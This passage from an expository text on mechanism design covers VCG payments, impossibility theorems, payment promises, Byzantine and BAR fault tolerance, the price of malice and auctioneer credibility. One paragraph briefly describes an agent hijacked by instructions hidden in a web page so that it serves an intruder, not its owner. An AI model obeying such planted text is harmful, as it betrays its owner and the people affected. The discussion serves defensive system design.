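A designer could also invent mechanisms with many rounds, partial disclosures and counter-offers. By the *revelation principle*, a strategyproof direct mechanism can reach any result that these mechanisms reach in dominant strategies, with the same payments. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives a short proof. Suppose each agent in some mechanism has a dominant strategy s<sub>i</sub>, which picks an action for each of its possible types. Build a new mechanism in which agents only report their types. A central computer works out the action s<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>) for each report and applies the old rules to those actions. If an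 agent of type θ<sub>i</sub> reported θ′<sub>i</sub> instead, the computer would play s<sub>i</sub>(θ′<sub>i</sub>) for it. That action was no better for the agent than s<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>) under the old rules, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

The principle also covers equilibria in which agents rely on beliefs about each other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that an agent with a reason to lie in the new mechanism would have had a reason "to lie to himself" in the old one. For example, in the direct version of the first-price auction where both bidders bid half their value, the bidders report their values and the auctioneer charges the winner half of its report. Reporting the truth is an equilibrium because the auctioneer does the halving for them. It isn't a dominant strategy, since a bidder who expects its rival to exaggerate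 may want to misreport its own value.

Because of this principle, we can prove that no mechanism achieves a given goal by ruling out only the truthful direct ones. The principle is less useful as practical advice. Dash and colleagues note that a direct mechanism moves all the calculation to the centre and assumes that agents can work out and report their complete preferences, though a step-by-step procedure may need far less information.

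### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The second-price rule is a special case of a mechanism that works for almost any joint decision, provided that agents care about money and can pay it. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it between 1961 and 1973, and it is usually called VCG. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome. The centre chooses the outcome a* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

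p<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>b</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(b) − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(a*)

The first term is the highest total value the other agents could have had if the centre had ignored i. The second is the total they actually get. Each agent therefore pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

Telling the truth is best for agent i. Its value for a* minus this payment is v<sub>i</sub>(a*) + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>(a*), minus a term that its report cannot affect. It therefore does best when the centre chooses the outcome with the highest total of agent i's true value and the others' reported values. The centre chooses that outcome if agent i reports truthfully. A false report can only lead to an outcome with the same total or a lower one.

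In the telephone system, if MCI were absent, AT&T would carry the call at a cost of 20 cents, so the other carriers' total value would be −20. With MCI present, that total is 0. MCI's payment is −20 − 0 = −20, so it receives 20 cents, as under the second-price rule.

Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein used Clarke's version of the rule, the Clarke tax, to let a group of agents choose a joint plan by voting. The money collected has to leave the group, a waste that Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe as the price of stability. Suppose one firm would gain 5 more from sharing a north depot than a south one, while two other firms would each gain 2 more from the south. The centre chooses north, because 5 is more than the other two firms' combined 4, and the first firm pays 4. If the centre passed this money on to the other two firms, each could get more by exaggerating how much it wanted the south depot,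 as long as north still won.

### Buying a route

Suppose a buyer wants to send data across a network whose links belong to different owners. Links A and B together form one path, and link C alone forms another. Carrying the data costs A's owner 2, B's owner 3 and C's owner 9, but the buyer doesn't know these costs. Under VCG, the owners report their costs and the buyer takes the cheapest path. The buyer pays the owner of each link on that path the reported cost of the cheapest path without that link, minus the reported cost of the other links on the chosen path.

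| Link | Its cost | Cheapest path without it | Other links on the chosen path | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The buyer pays 13 for a path that costs 5, although C's owner could have done the job for 9. Each owner on the path is paid the most they could have bid and still won, given the other's honest bid. A's owner, for example, could have bid up to 6 before C became cheaper. The path through A and B costs 4 less than C, and because it needs both links, the buyer pays each owner that saving on top of their link's cost.

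It might seem that the buyer should simply take C whenever the payments to A and B exceed 9. But if A bids a and B bids b, the payments come to (9 − b) + (9 − a), which falls as the bids rise. Honest bids would then lose A and B the job, and they could win it only by exaggerating their costs. (The calculation also assumes that A and B really have different owners, not one owner posing as two.)

*Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* gives an extreme case, in which a path of n links that cost nothing competes with a single link that costs 1. VCG pays 1 to every link on the free path, so a buyer could pay 100 for a free path of 100 links. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, proved that other strategyproof mechanisms have the same weakness. If two separate paths have n links each and cost c(P) and c(Q), with P the cheaper, then for some division of these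 costs among the links, any such mechanism has to pay at least

c(P) + ½ · n · (c(Q) − c(P))

If the paths have ten links each and cost 50 and 60, this comes to 100. VCG would pay 150.

A buyer who knows how the links' costs are distributed can pay less on average. For several natural distributions, Elkind and colleagues found a mechanism that pays at most a logarithmic factor more than the path's true cost, while VCG pays about √n times that cost. Their mechanism is also strategyproof, but it doesn't always choose the cheapest path, so the buyer has to choose between using the network efficiently and spending less.

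### Voting without payments

VCG works because an agent that changes the decision has to pay for it. Many groups cannot use payments, or don't want to. Suppose several firms vote on three sites for a shared depot, and the site with the most votes wins. A firm whose favourite has no chance does better by voting for its second choice, so the votes don't show which site each firm prefers.

No method of counting votes can solve this in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible and agents may rank them in any order, every strategyproof rule makes one agent a dictator, whose favourite always wins. The theorem covers any rule that chooses an outcome from the agents' rankings without using payments. Nisan derives it from an earlier theorem by Kenneth Arrow on combining individual rankings into a group ranking.

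With only two sites, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the site a firm likes less can only help that site win. With three or more, voting can still be strategyproof if the designer can rule out some rankings. For example, if all the sites lie along one road and every firm prefers sites nearer to its own base, the group can choose the median of the firms' favourite sites. A firm whose favourite is north of the median can move the median only by claiming to prefer a site south of it, which moves the median further from the firm's favourite. But if firms also care about rent or parking, their rankings may not follow the order of the sites along the road, and the median rule may no longer be strategyproof.

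### Trading without a subsidy

Even with payments, good outcomes can cost more than the participants are willing to pay. Suppose a parcel scanner is worth $40 to the firm that owns it and $60 to a potential buyer, and each firm knows only its own value. Trade is efficient whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Under VCG, with no payments when they don't trade, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60, so somebody else has to supply the missing $20. The shortfall arises because each firm gains $20, for a total of $40, while the trade creates only $20.

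Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer procedure avoids the problem. They assumed that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. Then no mechanism has an equilibrium that meets all three of these conditions:

- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

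Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Efficient trade would need an average subsidy of at least $16.67 per pair of firms, which equals the average gain per pair from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best rule has them trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's, so the firms with values of $40 and $60 don't trade. Under this rule, 28% of pairs trade, compared with 50% under efficient trade, but firms still get 84% of the possible gains because the missed trades are the ones worth least.

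In one procedure that achieves this result, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite use, the seller names two thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer names two thirds of its value plus $8.33. The seller with a value of $40 asks for $51.67 and the buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade. Each side gives up some deals to get a better price in others.

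The theorem depends on which values are possible. If the scanner is worth either $10 or $40 to the seller and either $0 or $30 to the buyer, a fixed price of $20 produces every efficient trade without a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite use an example of this kind to show that efficient trade without a subsidy becomes impossible again once every value in between has even a small chance of occurring.

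Recent work has measured how much efficiency such rules must give up. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the buyer's and seller's values are independent, the best unsubsidised mechanism always achieves at least half of the ideal gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Earlier results had placed the guaranteed share between 31.7% and 73.6%. The best mechanism depends on how the values are distributed, but a simpler procedure is to toss a coin to decide which side names a take-it-or-leave-it price. According to *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025), this gives the traders at least about 32% of the ideal gains in equilibrium.

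These guarantees don't hold if the values are correlated, for example if both firms' values depend on the same forecast of demand. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a proof that, in that case, no mechanism with an exactly balanced budget can guarantee any fixed share of the gains.

Public projects have a similar shortfall. Suppose a shared gate costs $100 and is worth $50, $40 and $30 to three firms. The gate is worth building, but only if all three firms benefit. Under VCG, each firm pays the part of the cost that the others' values don't cover. The firms therefore pay $30, $20 and $10, leaving $40 unpaid. Nisan shows that changing the payments doesn't solve the problem, because a strategyproof mechanism that always makes the efficient choice and never leaves a firm worse off cannot, in general, recover the full cost.

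### Auctions for bundles

In a *combinatorial auction*, agents bid for combinations of items. Suppose the city auctions the loading bay for the morning and the afternoon. Firm A would pay $100 for the whole day but has no use for half of it. Firm B would pay $60 for the morning and firm C $60 for the afternoon. VCG gives the bay to B and C, who value it at $120 in total. Without B, the bay would go to A, who values it at $100. With B, the only other firm to benefit is C, which values its half at $60, so B pays the difference of $40. C pays $40 for the same reason. The city therefore gets $80, although A offered $100.

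With two items, an agent has to report three values, one for each item and one for the pair. With m items there are 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 bundles, which is more than a million for 20 items. The agent may have to plan a whole day's deliveries to find out what one bundle is worth.

The auctioneer then has to find the combination of winning bids with the highest total value. Dash and colleagues note that this problem is *NP-hard*. Researchers believe that no method can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. Even finding an answer that is guaranteed to be close to the best is hard. To set the payments, the auctioneer has to solve the problem once with all the agents and again with each agent left out in turn, so an auction with 50 bidders requires solving it 51 times.

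An auction can stop being strategyproof if the auctioneer settles for a roughly good combination. Honest reporting was each agent's best strategy because the auctioneer always found the best outcome for the reported values. If the auctioneer may miss that outcome, an agent can sometimes gain by reporting false values that lead the auctioneer to a better one.

Nisan describes a way round this when each agent either wins or loses and has only one private number, as in the telephone system. The designer can use any selection method in which a winner never loses by improving its bid, and pay or charge each winner the worst bid that would still have won. Such a mechanism is strategyproof even if its choices are only approximately best. For more complicated preferences, Dash and colleagues mention iBundle, an auction in which prices rise in rounds. An agent only has to find the bundles it likes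 best at the current prices, rather than work out the value of every bundle.

### An outsider who can only promise payments

So far, the designer could write the rules and collect payments. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) consider an outsider with much less power, such as a network manager who cannot change the network's protocols. The outsider cannot ban actions or fine anyone, but can promise to pay agents for taking certain actions. The agents must believe the promises, and the outsider must be able to see what the agents do. The paper's only assumption about the agents' rationality is that they avoid *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better.

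In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. The fast provider is worth 6 to an agent that has it to itself, and the slow one is worth 4. If both agents choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, and promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The table shows these promises as "+ 10", with agent 1's payoff first:

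| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses fast** | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 chooses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, since 13 is more than 4 and 6 is more than 2. Agent 2 does better with the slow one, since 4 is more than 3 and 12 is more than 6. They choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

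To steer the agents to a particular combination of strategies z, the outsider has to make up for what each could gain by departing from it alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the lowest possible cost is

k(z) = Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>x<sub>i</sub></sub> (U<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>−i</sub>) − U<sub>i</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>−i</sub>))

Here U<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>−i</sub>) is agent i's payoff if it plays x<sub>i</sub> while the others keep to z. The cost is zero exactly when z is already an equilibrium, as it is with the two providers. For the two couriers, "both carry" isn't an equilibrium on a single morning, because each would get 3 instead of 2 by refusing. Making it one costs 1 + 1 = 2. The city could promise each firm 1 if both carry and 2 if it carries while the other refuses. Carrying would then never be worse than refusing and would sometimes be better,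 so both firms would carry and the city would pay the 2.

Promises that cost nothing in equilibrium still carry some risk. The outsider needs to have the money in case an agent makes a mistake. The scheme also depends on the agents not making side deals. If both agents in the example chose the fast provider, they would get 16 between them instead of 10, and agent 1 could share its payment with agent 2.

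It can also be hard to work out which promises to make. The formula gives the cheapest way to reach one combination of strategies, but an outsider may be content with any of several. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, proved that finding the cheapest promises is then NP-hard, even with two agents and a budget of zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz had earlier published a proof that the problem was hard, but other researchers found an error in it. The same researchers showed that the pair's method for a supposedly easier version did not always find the cheapest promises.

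If agents have private types, even unlimited money may not be enough, because the outsider sees their actions but not their types. Suppose the outsider wants one type to choose "up" and another to choose "down". Without any promised bonuses, the first type would get 7 more from "down", and the second would get 1 more from "up". No pair of bonuses can work for both types, because the bonus for "up" would have to be at least 7 more than the bonus for "down" to persuade the first type, and at least 1 less to persuade the second.

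Monderer and Tennenholtz found that promises can still help in VCG auctions, where bidders might agree to use fewer bundles. For example, they could treat 20 items as five fixed lots, so that each bidder reports 31 values instead of more than a million. Keeping to the lots is an equilibrium, but a bidder might worry that the others won't do so. An outsider can promise each bidder a large payment if it keeps to the lots and at least one other bidder doesn't. If the auctioneer never gives a bidder items that add nothing to the value of its bundle, every bidder then does best to keep to the lots and report its true values for them, so the outsider never has to pay.

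## Why selfish agents are easier to design for than malicious ones

A promise of money steers only an agent whose owner wants money. It has no effect on an agent that has broken down, and it may be too small to sway an owner who would pay to see the system fail. In 2002 Joan Feigenbaum and Scott Shenker, who helped to bring mechanism design to computer networks, divided agents by intention into four kinds, which correspond to obedient, faulty, selfish and malicious ones. A sensor in a network that tracks vehicles could be any of them:

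| Kind | What it does | The sensor | Effect of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Follows the prescribed strategy even when another would pay better | Reports every vehicle it detects | None |
| Faulty | Departs from it because something has gone wrong | Repeats old readings because its clock has stopped | None, though its owner may repair it sooner |
| Selfish | Does whatever gains its own side the most | Stays silent to save its battery | Changes its behaviour if the fine exceeds the gain |
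| Malicious | Aims at harm, even at a cost to itself | Invents vehicles to ruin the map | Depends on how much the harm is worth to it |

Shneidman and Parkes classify agents slightly differently. Besides selfish agents, they describe "irrational" ones, which act strategically but not in the way the designer modelled. Some can't work out their best strategy, and simpler rules may help them behave as modelled. Others seem irrational only because the designer looked at too short a period, as with a company that accepts losses this year to drive out a competitor.

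A selfish agent can look malicious. Suppose firm B's agent fills the city's booking system with false reservations, so that firm A can't get a loading bay and loses customers to B. B is selfish, because it would stop if the sabotage cost more than the customers were worth. But it is still hard to design for, because its reward comes from outside the system. The city knows what a reservation costs, but not what A's customers are worth to B.

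A hijacked agent is even harder to design for. Someone might take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads, so that it serves the intruder's aims instead of its owner's. Even if the intruder is selfish and only wants money, fines don't deter them, because the owner pays. Fines only give the owner a reason to protect the agent better.

Halpern (2008) suggests in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that players who seem malicious are perhaps better seen as rational players whose utilities the other players don't know. On this view, selfish and malicious agents differ partly in what the designer knows about them.

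### What a deposit can deter

Suppose a marketplace takes a deposit from each agent and keeps it if it catches the agent cheating. An agent gains 10 by cheating, and the marketplace catches half of all cheats, though too late to recover the 10. With a deposit of 30, a selfish agent would lose 15 on average to gain 10, so it stays honest. Any deposit above 20 would be enough to deter it.

Now suppose an agent also values the damage to others at 100. Cheating is worth 110 to it, so the deposit has to be above 220. In general, if cheating gains g, the harm is worth h to the agent, and the marketplace catches it with probability q, the deposit D has to satisfy

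D > (g + h) / q

The designer can often estimate g, the money or goods an agent gains by cheating, from the marketplace's rules, but can't estimate h from them. If a malicious agent will accept any loss to cause the damage, no deposit is large enough to deter it.

A very large deposit also costs honest agents money if the marketplace sometimes convicts them wrongly. If it does so in one trade out of a hundred, a deposit of 30 costs an honest agent 0.30 per trade on average, while a deposit of 220 costs 2.20. With the larger deposit, honest agents will leave if a typical trade earns them 2. Better detection harms them less, provided it doesn't produce more false convictions. If the marketplace caught 90% of cheats, a deposit a little above 122 would deter the agent that values the damage at 100.

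A deposit can still limit an attacker that it can't deter. An attacker with 1,000 to spend loses an average of 5 per attack when the deposit is 30, so it can afford about 200 attacks. If the deposit is 120, it loses 50 per attack and can afford about 20. (Expelling it after the first conviction would do more, if it could not return under another name.)

A deposit of 30 works as well on a thousand selfish agents as on one, because each makes the same comparison. Each additional malicious agent, however, adds to the damage.

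### Spite

Some agents, which Shneidman and Parkes call anti-social, will accept a limited loss to harm others. Such spite can affect even a second-price auction, where selfish bidders do best by bidding honestly.

Suppose the loading bay is worth $100 to firm A and $60 to firm B. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays $60 and gains $40. If B knows A's value and bids $99 instead, A still wins but gains only $1, and B pays nothing. A selfish B is indifferent between the two bids, so the slightest spite is enough to make it bid $99. But if B misjudges A's value and bids $110, it wins the bay and pays $100 for something worth $60 to it.

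When bidders don't know each other's values, this risk limits the overbidding. Suppose each of two bidders counts a dollar of the other's gain as a loss of s dollars to itself, and their values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids

b(v) = (s + (1 + s)v) / (1 + 2s)

If s is 0, this is the honest bid. If s is ½, the bid is ¼ + ¾v, so a bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.7, and one with no use for the bay bids 0.25. The average price rises from one third to one half, so the seller profits from the bidders' spite.

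An honest bid is still a selfish bidder's best response to a spiteful rival, so the auction remains strategyproof. But strategyproofness doesn't stop the rival from reducing what the bidder gains by bidding honestly. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a losing bid doesn't affect the price. A spiteful bidder would still have reason to bid higher, to keep its rival from winning.

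Spiteful agents respond to prices like selfish ones, but at a different rate. An agent with s = ½ that can do 200 worth of damage values the damage at 100, so the deposit of just over 220 would deter it. A designer can allow for spite by estimating an upper limit on s. Malice becomes a different problem when s has no limit or the designer can't estimate one.

### Limiting how many deviate

Engineers can't predict what a broken computer will do by considering its goals, because it has none. *Byzantine fault tolerance*, a method for building reliable computer systems, assumes only that no more than a certain number of computers deviate from the prescribed strategy. It makes no assumption about why they deviate or what they do instead.

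Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport introduced the standard problem in 1980. As Halpern describes it, n soldiers must decide whether to attack or retreat, and up to t of them may be traitors. All the loyal soldiers must reach the same decision. If there are no traitors and everyone starts with the same preference, they must choose it.

If the t traitors can only fall silent, t + 1 rounds of messages are enough for the loyal soldiers to agree. In each round, every soldier passes on everything it has heard. At the end, a soldier attacks if it has heard of anyone who wanted to. This news could reach one loyal soldier and not another only if a different traitor fell silent partway through each round, which is impossible because there are more rounds than traitors.

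If traitors can lie, the procedure fails, and agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the soldiers are traitors. A service that keeps copies of its records on four computers shows why. If one computer may be faulty, a user can wait for only three replies, because the fourth may never come. Any two groups of three computers share at least two members, so at least one correct computer belongs to both and can carry the latest record from one group to the other. With only three computers, the user can wait for only two replies, and two groups of two may share only the faulty computer. In general, tolerating f faulty computers requires 3f + 1 computers in total.

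Halpern explains why this field has mostly ignored payoffs. An attacker may want to delay a decision or make the others disagree, and nobody knows how much it values either result. It is simpler to prove that the system works whatever the attacker wants.

The limit on the number of faulty computers is reasonable when faults are independent, since four computers out of ten will rarely break in the same week. But selfish owners often have the same motive. Suppose ten people agree to store one another's files, and each can free up disk space by secretly deleting what the others sent. If one of them benefits from doing this, all ten probably do. A system built to tolerate three deviating computers guarantees nothing if all ten deviate. The 70% of Gnutella nodes that seemed to share no files were more than twice the third that such a system can tolerate, and Shneidman and Parkes point out that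 a network can't ignore so many of its members.

Incentives can keep all ten owners honest, but a scheme designed only for selfish agents may fail if a single disk returns garbage.

### A backup service for selfish and broken computers

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) combined the two methods. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic (meaning obedient) and rational (meaning selfish). The Byzantine class covers everything else, including broken computers, attackers, and computers with aims the designers didn't foresee. The design tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine computers out of n, even if all the others are selfish.

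The researchers used this model to build BAR-B, a service whose members back up files on each other's computers. It was meant for groups such as 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory, or 50 charities with refurbished machines. Each member provides disk space and may use the same amount on other members' computers. The owner's program encrypts a file and spreads pieces of it over several computers, with enough redundancy to recover the file if some of those computers fail. In a group of ten, of which two may be Byzantine, a member has to provide about 1.3 gigabytes of space for each gigabyte it backs up.

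Whoever stores a piece signs a receipt for it. When the owner presents the receipt, the storer must return the piece, show that the 30-day storage period has ended, or show that the owner has replaced the piece. Members recovering from a crash get some extra time. Any other signed answer, together with the receipt, proves that the storer broke the rules, and the other members then expel it.

Silence is harder to punish, because the owner may complain of getting no answer while the storer denies receiving a request, and nobody else can tell who is lying. BAR-B has a *witness*, a referee program that the members' computers run jointly, so they all have a record of the request and the missing answer. Sending every file through the witness would be slow, so the owner first registers only a summary and contacts the storer directly. The storer knows that if it doesn't respond, the full request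 will come through the witness and make more work for it. With this threat in place, storing a two-megabyte file took 40% less time and a fifth of the traffic.

The designers also had to make sure that dishonesty didn't save anyone effort. The computers take turns proposing actions, and when one is late, the others must either pass on its proposal or report that none arrived. The report would normally be shorter, so a selfish computer could save bandwidth by always sending it. BAR-B therefore pads the report to the length of the longest possible proposal. Computers that send messages at the wrong time have to do extra work, called penance.

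Selfishness also raises the number of computers the service needs from 3f + 1 to 3f + 2. The member whose turn it is to propose wants the group to adopt its proposal, and could obstruct the others when they try to move on without it. The designers therefore exclude that member from the steps that end its turn, and add another computer to take its place.

In tests with 11 computers, enough to tolerate three Byzantine ones, BAR-B stored 100 megabytes in 219 seconds and retrieved them in 90. Recovering everything after a disk failure took just under six minutes. Agreeing on a single step took less than 60 milliseconds with five computers and 175 with 23. An earlier protocol, which assumed that all non-faulty computers would obey it, took about 15 milliseconds on weaker machines. The experiments show that the service was fast enough for backups, but most included no failures, so the evidence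 that it withstands selfish and Byzantine members comes from proofs.

These proofs rely on strong assumptions. A trusted authority must decide who may join and give each member one identity, which rules out most open systems. Membership must be worth much more than the resources it requires, so that no selfish member will risk losing its backups to save a little bandwidth. Selfish members must also act separately, because Aiyer and colleagues count colluders as Byzantine. If four of the 11 members agreed to delete files together, the guarantee would no longer hold.

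Selfish members must expect the Byzantine ones to do whatever would hurt them most. In *Regret Freedom Isn't Free*, Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011) looked for something stronger, a strategy that is best for a selfish agent whatever failures occur. They found that many fault-tolerant systems can't have one, because precautions against failure waste effort if nothing fails. They suggest strategies that are best given the failures an agent expects, though the agent may regret its choice if those expectations are wrong. Fault tolerance therefore makes an agent's best strategy depend on its beliefs, unlike in a second-price auction.

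Combined models also suit simpler arrangements, in which one computer hands out tasks to many others over the internet. Mosteiro's *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Internet Computing* assumes that malicious workers always return a wrong result, altruistic workers always return the right one, and selfish workers choose whether to do the work or cheat. Incentives influence the selfish workers, and voting guards against the malicious ones. For example, if five workers get the same task and no more than two are malicious, the majority is right as long as the incentives keep the selfish workers honest.

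### Equilibria that survive coalitions and faults

In 2006 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Halpern gave general definitions that separate an agent's incentive to deviate from the harm it can do. A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no group of up to k agents can make all its members better off by deviating together. It is *t-immune* if agents that keep to their strategies never do worse than they expected, even when up to t others behave arbitrarily. It is *(k, t)-robust* if it is t-immune and remains k-resilient when up to t other agents behave arbitrarily.

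*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) illustrates the difference with agents at a bargaining table. Suppose each gets 2 if they all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k, since no agent can get more than 2. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single agent that crashes leaves all the others with 0.

Honest bidding in the loading-bay auction has the same weakness. It is 1-resilient because no bidder gains by deviating alone, but a spiteful rival can cut the winner's gain from $40 to $1, so it is not 1-immune.

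An ordinary equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, because it guarantees only that no agent can gain by deviating alone. A designer may not be able to get a stronger guarantee, since a game may have no equilibrium that provides one. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) also defines approximate versions, which allow a small gain from deviating or a small loss to the others.

Halpern summarises results on how many agents a system needs to be robust without a trusted mediator. A mediator could collect everyone's private information and tell each agent what to do. More than 3k + 3t agents can achieve the same result by exchanging messages, without knowing one another's utilities. When k and t are both 1, this takes seven agents. Six are enough if they know the utilities and can jointly impose a punishment that leaves every agent worse off. With cryptography and a trusted list of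 everyone's public keys, three are enough, provided they won't cheat for a very small gain.

### The price of malice

A designer also needs to know how much damage to expect when an equilibrium isn't immune to malicious agents. Researchers already used the *price of anarchy* to compare the worst equilibrium among selfish agents with the best result a planner could achieve. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) proposed the *price of malice*, which compares the worst equilibrium when some agents are malicious with the worst when all are selfish.

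In their example, a computer virus can spread through a square grid of 10,000 computers, each connected to its immediate neighbours. Each owner can install protection at a cost of 1. The virus then starts at a random computer and, if that computer is unprotected, infects the whole unprotected region around it. The owner of each infected computer loses 100. An owner in an unprotected region of k computers therefore expects to lose 100k/10,000, and has no reason to buy protection unless the region has more than 100 computers.

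In one equilibrium, the owners in every second column install protection, which leaves each unprotected column as a separate region of exactly 100 computers. Half the owners pay 1 each and the other half each expect to lose 1, for a total of 10,000. A planner could reduce the total to about 4,700 by protecting a grid of lines that leaves blocks of 25 unprotected computers.

Now suppose that nine owners, one in each of nine successive protected columns, only pretend to have installed protection. Their computers join ten unprotected columns into a single region of 1,009 computers, where each owner's risk is about ten times what it seemed. Nine liars among 10,000 owners nearly double the total cost, to about 19,000. The extra cost grows roughly with the square of the number of liars, because each one exposes more owners and makes the virus more likely to reach them. The example assumes that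 the liars are in the worst possible places.

It also assumes that the selfish owners don't know about the liars. Moscibroda and colleagues also considered selfish owners who know how many liars there are, but not who they are, and who prepare for the worst case. More of these owners buy protection, which also shields their neighbours. The researchers conclude that malicious agents can therefore sometimes reduce the total cost, an effect they call the "Fear Factor".

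A designer can lower a high price of anarchy with taxes or payments. Moscibroda and colleagues argue that a high price of malice is harder to lower because malicious agents don't respond to rules or financial incentives. The designer often has to keep them out, or at least keep their number small. This holds for the agents in their model, which will accept any loss, but a spiteful owner who still cares about losses might admit to having no protection if the fine for lying were high enough.

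### Assuming self-interest or assuming hostility

Hume's knave pursues his private interest, so Hume could hope to steer him with checks. Those checks might not work on someone who wanted to ruin the government. Dash and colleagues call mechanism design "beautiful but brittle" because it models agents as rational and then optimises for that model. A security engineer instead starts from the worst an agent could do. Reid and colleagues follow the security engineer's approach when they advise organisations to treat unknown agents as possibly hostile where no authority governs both sides.

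The economic approach fits much of what owners have done. The people who used BitTyrant, split acknowledgements, or shared no files on Gnutella had something to gain and did not need to want the network to fail. Rules that remove such gains can work for any number of strangers. A system that treated everyone as hostile would lose much of its purpose. For example, if each courier firm planned for the worst the other could do, neither would carry a parcel.

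However, designing for selfish agents assumes that every agent in the system is self-interested, and a single hijacked agent makes that assumption false. The designer of an open system also can't know who outside it would gain from sabotaging it. Byzantine fault tolerance doesn't help when a company's agent negotiates with one stranger, because it needs enough honest agents to outvote a dishonest one. Treating the other agent as hostile here mostly means checking what it sends and limiting what the company's own agent can lose.

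The stakes should decide how much checking is worthwhile. If a check costs $1 and always stops an attack that would cost $10,000, it pays for itself when more than one deal in 10,000 is hostile. If the company can lose only a $12 book, the check pays only when more than one deal in 12 is hostile. So the same unknown agent may deserve suspicion when it asks for access to a payment system and very little when it orders a book. (Attackers also choose their targets, so a low rate of attacks on cheap deals says little about expensive ones.)

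The two approaches can also support each other. Mitchell, Shoham and Teague, in *Distributed algorithmic mechanism design and network security*, argue for a theory that covers honest, selfish and malicious behaviour together, and add that designers can aim to limit the consequences of malice rather than prevent it. They also see a use for payments in security. If a routing scheme bills each computer for the traffic it sends, the billing records make it much harder to lie about where a packet came from.

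Mitchell and colleagues tried this combination on a system for sharing the cost of a broadcast among the people who receive it. They added digital signatures and further incentives, which stopped any malicious act that would have cost the attacker nothing in the original scheme. Following the protocol was an equilibrium if every agent was either honest or selfish. But they couldn't find a mechanism in which an agent would do best by taking part honestly and routing around dishonest computers, whatever the others did.

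A company whose agent negotiates refunds can use both approaches. It might let the agent approve up to $50 per case and $1,000 per day, and pass anything larger to a person. Within those limits, the agent can bargain as if the customer's agent were merely selfish, since even a hostile one can cost the company no more than $1,000 a day in refunds. Such a limit works because the company can afford to lose small amounts of money. Disclosing a customer's address can't be undone, so the company should not give the agent access to addresses at all.

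## Who carries out the rules, and who counts as one agent

A spending limit or an auction works only if somebody applies its rules as announced. A bidder in a second-price auction doesn't need to trust its rivals, but it does need to trust the auctioneer, who sees every bid and earns more when the price is higher. The proof that honest bidding is best also depends on each agent being a separate party, so it doesn't cover one owner who bids under two names or two owners who collude.

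### An auctioneer who invents a bid

Suppose firm A bids $100 for the loading bay and firm B bids $60. The auctioneer should charge A $60 but charges $99, claiming that another bidder offered that much. The bids are secret, so A can't check this. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted using a trusting elderly customer's full bid on every lot.

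Bidders who expect this have no reason to bid honestly. Ng, Parkes and Seltzer (2003) point out in *Strategyproof Computing* that the auction then degenerates into a first-price one, where each bidder has to guess what the others will do. Suspicious bidders may also stay away, according to *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021).

Akbarpour and Li call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't profit from breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows exactly what it should pay. An English auction is credible for a less obvious reason. Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and B drops out at $60. The auctioneer should now sell to A for $60, but could pretend that B is still bidding and carry on to $70. A's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100,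 so A would still be bidding at $70 with a probability of three quarters. The auctioneer would get $52.50 on average instead of a certain $60. In the sealed auction there is no such risk, because the auctioneer has already seen A's bid. (If B dropped out at $20, pretending would pay, so the auctioneer has to set a minimum price of $50 at the start.)

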